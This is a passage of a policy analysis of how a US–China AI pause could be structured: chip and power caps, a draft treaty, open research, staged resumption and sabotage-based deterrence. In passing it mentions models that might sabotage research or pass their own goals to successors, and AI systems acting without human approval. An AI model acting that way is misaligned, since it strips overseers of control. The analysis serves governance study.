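| Equal caps of 35 million | 35 | 6.8 | 5.1 | Loses 4–6 months |
| Equal caps of 10 million | 10 | 6.8 | 1.5 | Loses most or all of it |
| Each country frozen at its starting stock | 35 | 3.6 | 9.7 | None |
| Each may grow by 20% a year | 50 | 5.2 | 9.7 | None |
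| Each may add 2 million a year | 39 | 6.8 | 5.7 | Loses 3–5 months |

Equal caps at the American level would stop only American companies from adding chips. At its present pace, China would need almost 20 years to reach the cap. But Nvidia and Google would have 21 million H100-equivalents a year to sell elsewhere. If China could buy one year's worth, its stock would reach 26 million and the ratio of American to Chinese chips would fall to 1.3. Export controls would then do more than the cap to preserve the balance. Equal caps of 10 million would force American companies to switch off more than two thirds of their chips, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

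Under a freeze in proportion to current stocks, the United States would give up only the month of lead it would otherwise gain. The freeze would keep the absolute gap at 31 million instead of letting it grow to 70 million, and it would prevent most of the hardware overhang. It would also protect the United States against a surge in Chinese production, but not against a slump in American investment, because a cap doesn't require anyone to buy chips.

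The difficulty is political. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports the objection that Beijing might accept equality in AI but never a deal that wrote American superiority into its terms. It adds that, if so, there may be no deal both sides would accept. That seems too pessimistic for a cap that lasts only two years.

The effect of capping only growth depends on how the cap is defined. If both countries may grow by the same percentage, the ratio stays the same while the gap widens, from 31 million to 45 million in the example. If both may add the same number of chips, the ratio shifts in China's favor. In Plan A, countries hold economic growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading the permits, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Trading could change the ratio, since a country short of chips could sell permits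 it couldn't use.

Proportional caps also require the two countries to agree on how much compute each starts with. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the estimates used here give 9.7 to 1. The difference is equivalent to four to seven months of lead, about as much as the entire American lead today. Under proportional caps, China would want to declare its smuggled chips, and perhaps the ones it rents abroad, because each would raise its limit. That would help inspectors, since China would want to hide the same chips under an equal cap low enough to bind.

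### Limits on data centers and chip factories

Albert Wenger, an American venture capitalist, would limit electricity instead. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written before Xi's September visit, he proposes that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of data centers each may add. The checks would be modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, with governments declaring their large sites, keeping accounts of processors and memory, and admitting inspectors. A gigawatt site is easy to find because satellites can detect the building and its heat. Wenger calls the limit coarse but expects it to cause a significant delay, since AI that improves itself would need enormous new capacity.

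The weakness of limiting construction is that companies can put better chips in old buildings. If neither country could add any power, and Nvidia's 5.4-fold efficiency figure for Rubin holds, American companies could still install all 42 million H100-equivalents they would have bought in two years by removing about 8 million older ones. They would end with 69 million, compared with 77 million without a limit. Chinese companies couldn't do the same with Huawei's chips, which use more electricity for the same work, so a strict power limit would favor the United States.

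A quota of a few gigawatts a year would probably cover everything China can now add, and the ratio would stay near 10 to 1. Over a longer period, the quota would take away China's advantage in electricity. Wenger would also let other countries build more to serve their own populations. American and Chinese companies would then have a reason to rent chips there, so the agreement would have to count chips by user as well as by location.

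Governments could freeze chip production. This would hold the ratio at 9.7 to 1 at first, and inspectors would watch a few foundries and memory plants instead of thousands of data centers. Both countries' stocks would wear out over time, China's sooner because more of its chips are already old.

The larger effect would come when production resumed. A freeze would stop Chinese companies before they had learned to make high-bandwidth memory in volume, while Korean companies could return to a process they already knew. Foundries in both countries could maintain their skills by making phone chips. A production freeze would cancel the slow shift toward China that a long pause might otherwise bring, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse it. It would also make hidden and smuggled chips more valuable, because nobody could buy new ones.

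### A draft treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods, has drafted a full treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last decades, under a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. The draft sorts training runs by size:

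| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors from both countries must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³ FLOP. All these limits are low. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 20 times as much compute as the highest one allows.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site and would update its register every 90 days. The threshold is based on the training limits, since 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster couldn't easily produce a forbidden model. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

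Because both sides face the same limits, extra chips would be no use for training while the treaty held. The council could also cap yearly chip production at a level that allows replacement and modest growth.

The treaty would normally allow chip sales between members, which would undo most of Washington's current export controls on China. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments, even when the buyer and seller are in the same country. The United States could therefore keep advanced machines out of China, but China could also block new ones for American factories. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a factory can keep supplying a country with chips long after that country leaves the treaty.

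The draft treaty would still allow some distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2, could train on about 50 billion tokens before reaching the limit of 10²² operations. Distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens. Chinese companies could therefore keep improving their existing models with American outputs without asking permission, at least until the treaty's technical body lowered the limit.

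The most unusual limits are the bans on research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The argument for these bans is that if algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, inspectors will have to look for clusters a third as large each year, and eventually inspect home computers.

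A ban would remove the advantage American companies get from running more experiments. It would also stop Chinese researchers from testing what they had learned about American methods, and keep Huawei's chip designs years behind Nvidia's. On the whole, whichever country was ahead when the pause began would stay ahead.

A ban on AI research would be hard to enforce equally in the two countries. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, few enough for inspectors to interview, and also propose resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. American employees would be much more likely than Chinese employees to report violations. A ban would also push researchers toward permitted work on medicine, robots and other specific applications, where China is relatively strong.

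The draft admits that it cedes the American technological lead. That is only partly true in the first few years, because American companies would keep the better models they already had. But the United States would give up the chance to extend that lead, along with much of its control over chip sales.

### Plan A and open research

Plan A would allow research but make it public. The plan starts with a temporary stop to all new training runs, and training later resumes under common rules, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. Both governments would control the supply of new chips. They would also know where at least 98.5% of existing chips are and keep those chips at sites where the other side's auditors can see how they are being used, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspection, and either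 government could eventually halt any of the chips.

At present stocks, the missing 1.5% would be about 525,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 54,000 in China, so the same detection rate would let the United States hide about ten times as much compute. Even 54,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed could repeat GPT-4's training in under two weeks. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project would secretly build AI better than top human experts before 2040.

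Companies would have to publish their training code, designs and experimental results, while customer data and model weights stayed secret. The scenario also has no new open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains the reasoning: any company with enough compute could use the published methods to train a comparable model, and all companies would be under the same compute ceiling. The project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. China would lose its strong position in open-weight models but gain the methods behind the best closed ones.

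The case for openness is that it makes rules easier to write and to check. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of the AI evaluator METR, describes how METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, wait for answers that lawyers had reviewed, and then spend months negotiating over what it could publish. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. If the research were open, outsiders could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at rival companies, who know the most, could point out violations as they happened.

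The same openness would give China access to American methods. Rivals have needed four to seven months to work out a major advance for themselves, and publication would remove roughly that much of the American lead. In the earlier model of copying, doubling the rate at which China copies would eventually cut a six-month lead to three months. Planned Obsolescence accepts that the United States would give up a large part of its lead.

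In the 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. He calls this "a serious concession to China" and thinks it is part of why China might sign. American negotiators could ask for something in return, such as a larger guaranteed advantage in chips.

The reply is only partly convincing. The United States stays ahead in compute in the scenario, but its lead eventually falls below two to one. Washington would give up much less by agreeing to openness if the chip ratio stayed near its present level, because methods that depend on scale would still help the country with more chips most. An agreement that combined open research with proportional chip caps would give China something valuable and still leave the United States clearly ahead. A compromise that required Washington to give up less would share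 the research with auditors but not with competitors. Planned Obsolescence predicts an arrangement like this, but describes it as a weaker check.

The two countries could both see a new method and still disagree about whether to ban it. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to forbid it, and the two presidents argue until Xi agrees to a joint ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements precisely to avoid settling disputes by threats. One of the scenario's creators replies that handling cases one by one would still be better than the present situation.

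Much would depend on whether new methods are allowed or banned by default. If a method is legal until both sides ban it, the country that discovers it can demand concessions for giving it up. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of approved methods, larger training runs could not use a new method until both sides approved it, so either government could block a discovery that helped the other.

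### Battleships and missile launchers

Governments have used fixed ratios before. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure, but American codebreakers read Tokyo's telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60%, so the American delegation held out for that. The signatories scrapped or canceled dozens of ships and largely stopped building battleships for over a decade.

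The navies competed in other ships instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies began building them to the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. A new treaty set one in 1930, and Japan did better in the types of ship whose numbers the first treaty had not limited. It was allowed 12 large cruisers to the United States' 18, 70% of the American tonnage in smaller cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

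The 1922 treaty also let the United States and Japan each turn two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Both ships that Japan converted took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 launchers on land and up to 950 on submarines, and the United States 1,054 and 710. The United States accepted the lower limits partly because it was already putting several warheads on each missile, which the agreement didn't restrict. American strategic warheads rose from roughly 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979. The Soviet Union later did the same with its larger missiles, and its warheads rose from about 2,500 to 5,000 by 1979. As a result, the United States went from having 2.3 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union to 1.8 times as many.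 Congress disliked the unequal launcher limits and asked that future treaties not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union.

A cap on the number of chips would have the same flaw as a cap on missile launchers, because it would ignore how much each one can do. The average Nvidia chip made in 2026 does about four times the work of an H100, and the average Huawei chip about 0.6 times. If the number of chips were frozen, American companies could still multiply their compute by replacing old chips with new ones. Counting H100-equivalents would fix this problem but would still leave out memory and software.

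The comparison with weapons is weakest for software. American warheads increased 1.6-fold in seven years, while algorithmic efficiency normally triples in one year. A cap on chips without any rule on research would soon limit only a small part of what determines a model's strength. Chips also stay useful for only about four years, whereas a battleship served for 20, so a cap would have to govern constant replacement. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which no navy could do with battleships.

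Unequal caps are safer for the United States than the naval ratio was. Japan built its own battleships and could start on larger ones as soon as it left the treaty, whereas China still depends on foreign chips and memory, and its own factories are slow. If China left a chip agreement, the ratio would change slowly unless the United States had sold it chips or equipment in the meantime.

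## Resuming in stages and deterring a sprint

If a pause ended on a fixed date, both countries would have reason to prepare a sprint, an all-out training effort that begins the moment the rules allow it. Suppose training could resume on January 1. Companies would free their clusters in December, and some would be tempted to start in mid-December. The usual penalty for breaking a pause is that the other side resumes too, but a country that breaks it two weeks before the end loses almost nothing when that happens. Both governments can foresee this, so each has reason to distrust the other in December, then in November, and so on backward, a process game theorists call unraveling.

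Investors cope much better with a firm end date than with an open-ended pause. Staged resumption can give them that date and still deter cheating. Training resumes on a known day but only at a modest size, so a country that cheats still has later stages to lose.

### A limit that doubles every six months

Suppose that after a two-year pause a developer can put 16 times as much compute into one run as before, and that companies have stopped adding chips. If the limit on each run starts at the size of the largest run before the pause and doubles every six months, the overhang takes four doublings, or two years, to release.

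By the earlier estimate for a single developer, each doubling of compute is worth about three months of normal progress. The table shows what a country would gain at each stage by ignoring the limit and using everything it had. If that gain is G and the penalty for a sprint would cost L, the sprint is a bad bet when the chance of punishment is above

G / (G + L)

The last column assumes that the penalty sets the offender back 12 months.

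| Months after restart | Permitted run | Gain from using all 16 | Gain in months of progress | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 times | 12 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 8 times | 9 | 43% |
| 12 | 4 | 4 times | 6 | 33% |
| 18 | 8 | 2 times | 3 | 20% |
| 24 | 16 | None | 0 | – |

The schedule mainly reduces what a developer can gain by racing legally. If every limit ended on one day, the first developer to finish a run would have a year's worth of progress to itself until its rivals caught up. Under the schedule, the first to finish a run at a new stage gains only three months' worth. Jumping one stage ahead illegally also gains three months' worth, whenever it happens. But a full sprint is most tempting on the first day, so inspections have to be strictest just when both sides are most eager to get back to work.

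The two-year figure assumes that the chip stock stays constant. If available compute kept growing 1.5-fold a year, the limit would take almost three years to catch up, and at 2.5-fold about six years. Above fourfold, it would never catch up, so a schedule this slow works best alongside a stockpile cap. At the 2026 rate of chip purchases, however, the overhang after two years would be only 2.2-fold, and the same schedule would release it in about seven months.

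Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If they tripled efficiency during the pause, the first permitted run would produce a model about five months of normal progress ahead of the last one trained before the pause. Negotiators could correct for this by starting at a third of the old size, which would add nine or ten months to the schedule. Even then, if efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year, not far below the normal 15-fold. A government that wanted a real slowdown would need a longer doubling time for the limit.

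### One schedule or two

A single limit for both countries would temporarily favor China. Suppose the largest possible Chinese training run is a tenth the size of the largest American one, both before and after the pause. The table gives run sizes relative to the largest American run before the pause.

| Months after restart | Largest American run | Largest Chinese run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
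| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 24 | 16 | 1.6 | 10 |

For the first six months the two countries could train equally large models, and the United States would need two years to recover its full advantage. In the meantime, it would still benefit somewhat from its extra chips, because it could carry out more experiments and permitted training runs at once.

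If each country instead started from its own largest run before the pause, the ratio would stay at 10. Washington would prefer that, but Beijing would have to sign an agreement that set a lower limit for China. A common limit that rises quickly might be an acceptable compromise, since it formally treats the two countries equally and gives China a real but temporary gain.

### What else could be loosened in steps

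Governments could also lower the minimum share of compute that companies must use for outside customers, from 100% in a full pause to the 70% that the AI Futures Project suggests for a slowdown. The group would start the share for published safety research at about 5% and raise it toward 25% if the arrangement worked. The initial share would be small enough to do little harm if companies secretly used all of it on capabilities. Auditors would measure models' capabilities along the way so that regulators could adjust the shares.

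A fixed percentage limit allows more research compute as the chip stock grows. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that leading companies now use about half of their compute for research and training. Half of the whole American stock of 35 million H100-equivalents would be 17.5 million. If the stock grew to 77 million during a two-year pause, companies would have that much research compute again once the minimum fell to 77%, leaving 23% for research and training. At 70% they would have more than before the pause, so the slowdown would depend entirely on the safety requirement. If only 5% of compute could go to improving models, companies would have about 3.9 million H100-equivalents for that work, a little over a fifth of the old amount. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities about as much as that 5% would.

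Equal minimums would help the country with more chips. China has stayed close partly by concentrating its chips on training, and a common percentage would prevent that. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and uses half for research and training, while China has 1 unit and uses 70%. The American advantage in research compute is then about 7 to 1. If both may use only 30%, the advantage rises to 10 to 1, which would add two or three months to the American lead.

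Another of the group's proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public would also usually get a model before its developer could use it for research. Unlike a fixed compute share, the rule slows progress more as AI becomes more capable, when the group thinks extra time is most valuable. Auditors would have to judge which uses count as AI research, and companies would argue for exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work.

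After a pause of more than nine months, every existing model would already be old enough to use for speeding up research, so the rule would affect only new models. A developer that finished a much stronger model three months ahead of its rivals could sell it at once but would have to wait nine months before using it to speed up its own research. It could still start doing so three months before its rivals could with their own models. But rivals have needed only four to seven months to work out some major advances, so they would have time during the wait to copy part of what made the model better.

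The nine-month rule would be risky for one country to adopt alone. If Chinese models trail by four to eight months, American researchers limited to nine-month-old models would be using tools one to five months behind the best Chinese ones.

Regulators could also make each stage depend on safety. In the regime the AI Futures Project prefers, outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the risk that each company's work will end in disaster, and the company has to stay below a limit, such as an existential risk of 1% a month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would create a total risk of about 42%. The group calls that enormously high, but in its example the risk from racing at full speed is 75%.

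This approach would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient method, which a compute limit can't do. But it depends on human judgment, and a government could pressure the assessors to help a favored company. The problem is worse between countries, because the country with more lenient assessors would move faster.

A notice period is much simpler. A developer would have to announce any run above a certain size some weeks ahead, and inspectors would check the cluster before the run began. If the notice period were as long as the slower country needed to restart, neither country could gain much from preparing in secret. About a month might be enough if both countries had readiness programs, compared with up to five months without them.

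A notice requirement works only if countries comply with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice.

### Who decides that the conditions are met

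In March 2026 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI, asked people who want a pause what specific measure would have to be met before a US–China agreement ended, who would decide whether it had been met, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes his questions.

The proposals so far answer these questions only in part. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says training would resume only after a long period of negotiations. The plan also has a later pause, when AI is roughly at the level of top human experts, which can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't learned to control AI well enough. But it sets no test that both governments would have to accept as proof that control is good enough. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's method for handling disputes: the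 countries would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it."

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this gap exists because any procedure that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. The essay cites the World Trade Organization as a better arrangement, since its dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results than raw power would. Kokotajlo replies that the team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design.

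The trade example also shows the limits of procedure. The organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A written procedure for ending an AI pause would still be worth having to settle smaller disputes, but it couldn't force either country to accept a result it considered disastrous.

Whether the pause continues or ends by default may matter more than who the judges are. If it continues until both governments agree to end it, whichever country gains from waiting can prolong it. Based on the earlier estimates, that country would probably be the United States in the first two years of a total halt and might be China after three. If either government can end the pause alone, it will last only until the more impatient one wants to resume.

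A reasonable compromise would be for each stage to begin on schedule unless a model failed a test the countries had agreed on beforehand. Each government could also delay a stage once, for perhaps three months. Neither could then block the other forever. But training might move ahead before anyone knew how to make the next models safe, which would defeat the purpose of the pause for people who fear extinction.

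Agreeing on the tests early would help because neither country would yet know which side they would favor. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests something similar for starting a pause. People who disagree about AI would choose warning signs now, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a pause if enough of those signs appeared. Those who expect no such signs should find this easy to accept. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* supports the idea but expresses doubt that anyone would honor it, because AI developers have passed many supposed red lines with almost no hesitation.

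Ball's remaining questions are about other countries. A pause between two countries might require the United States to stop its investors from funding laboratories elsewhere and its researchers from leaving, controls that Ball notes are typical of autocracies. Ball also asks whether the agreement should therefore cover every country able to host large data centers. If it didn't, the two governments would need a rule for what happens when a country outside the agreement approaches the frontier, since either could cite that as a reason to resume early.

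### Mutually assured compute destruction

To limit the overhang, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new data centers if the deal broke down. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's new chips would need regular permission codes from the other country to keep working. Each country would also build its new data centers in a third country within the other's reach. In the scenario, the American ones are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones are in Canada.

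Kokotajlo thinks that destroying equipment in a third country would be much less likely to start a world war than an attack on sites near American or Chinese cities. One critic doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centers put in Canada so that they would be easy to destroy. Kokotajlo replies that another country could host them instead, and that the host could ask for money and a say in how AI develops.

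The threat would deter China more than it would deter the United States. If both lost their new data centers in 2040, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth, the same ratio as before the deal. Forethought points out that China could punish an American violation only by giving up its own new data centers and most of its relative position. The United States would improve its relative position by punishing a Chinese violation, so its threats would be easier to believe.

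This imbalance would hardly exist in a two-year pause with chip purchases at the 2026 rate. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 11.3 with the new chips and 9.7 without them. The imbalance would matter more if the agreement had let China buy large numbers of American chips.

Forethought's biggest doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here that fear would protect the cheater, because the country that punished it would expect to lose its own data centers. The punishing country might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from rebuilding, and those could make up most of the economy by then. A government would do this only if it was still convinced that a very fast race could end in catastrophe, and a later government might not be.

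A cheater might also move too quickly to be stopped. With enough extra compute, it might finish the decisive research within days, or copy its models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centers. Kokotajlo answers that public research would reveal cheating at declared sites far sooner than monthly audits would. But the critical essay observes that experts would have to agree on what a suspicious training run meant, whereas radar can show a missile launch.

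A government might also use the threat for something unrelated to AI. For instance, China could destroy American data centers during a crisis over Taiwan if it thought its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Kokotajlo expects the potential losses to restrain both sides. Buterin sees one advantage over other ways of stopping AI: a country that used this switch would lose its own compute too.

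Forethought suggests making the threat more believable by letting highly reliable AI systems carry it out without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but also the chance for a person to catch a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

How much of this is worth doing depends on the size of the overhang. By the earlier estimates of how compute speeds up research, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take two or three months with 16 times the compute, but seven or eight months with 2.2 times. Moving new data centers abroad to guard against the smaller speedup seems excessive. The permission codes alone could be useful even in a short pause, because they allow small penalties. A country that ran a training job one stage too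 large might lose the use of its new chips for a few weeks. Its rival could threaten this far more credibly than it could threaten to destroy the chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage should deter countries from trying.

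They have little faith in a voluntary moratorium. Many proposals would stop training once models showed dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without good verification, each country would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think the fear of sabotage would restrain governments that don't trust each other's promises.

The country in the lead is the natural target for an attack, because the country behind has the most to gain from slowing it down. If the United States lost nine tenths of its chips and China lost none, the two would have about the same number, but at the 2026 rate of additions the United States would recover its old level in 18 months. If both lost nine tenths, the American lead would stay near 10 to 1 at first and then grow, because American companies add chips faster. An exchange of attacks would therefore leave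 China further behind, unless it also cut off supplies from Taiwan.

Those numbers show a serious weakness of sabotage, which can delay a determined country but can't stop one that keeps its factories, researchers and algorithms. The victim could also put its remaining chips into a single project, so the delay might be shorter than the loss of hardware suggests. It would have strong reasons to hide its work and consider retaliating. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's territory could also start a war far more easily than an attack on a data center in Mongolia.

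Uncertainty about what would provoke an attack is just as dangerous. A government could mistake a large commercial training run for a bid for dominance and attack it. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments agree on a clear escalation ladder, share information, allow inspections and perhaps build off-switches that several countries control. These additions bring their proposal much closer to the kind of agreement it was meant to make unnecessary.

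A total halt would give deterrence by sabotage the clear line it otherwise lacks, because any frontier training would cross it. Staged resumption would blur that line. In the seventh month of the schedule, a training run twice the old size would be allowed but one four times the old size would not, and a rival watching from outside might be unable to tell them apart.
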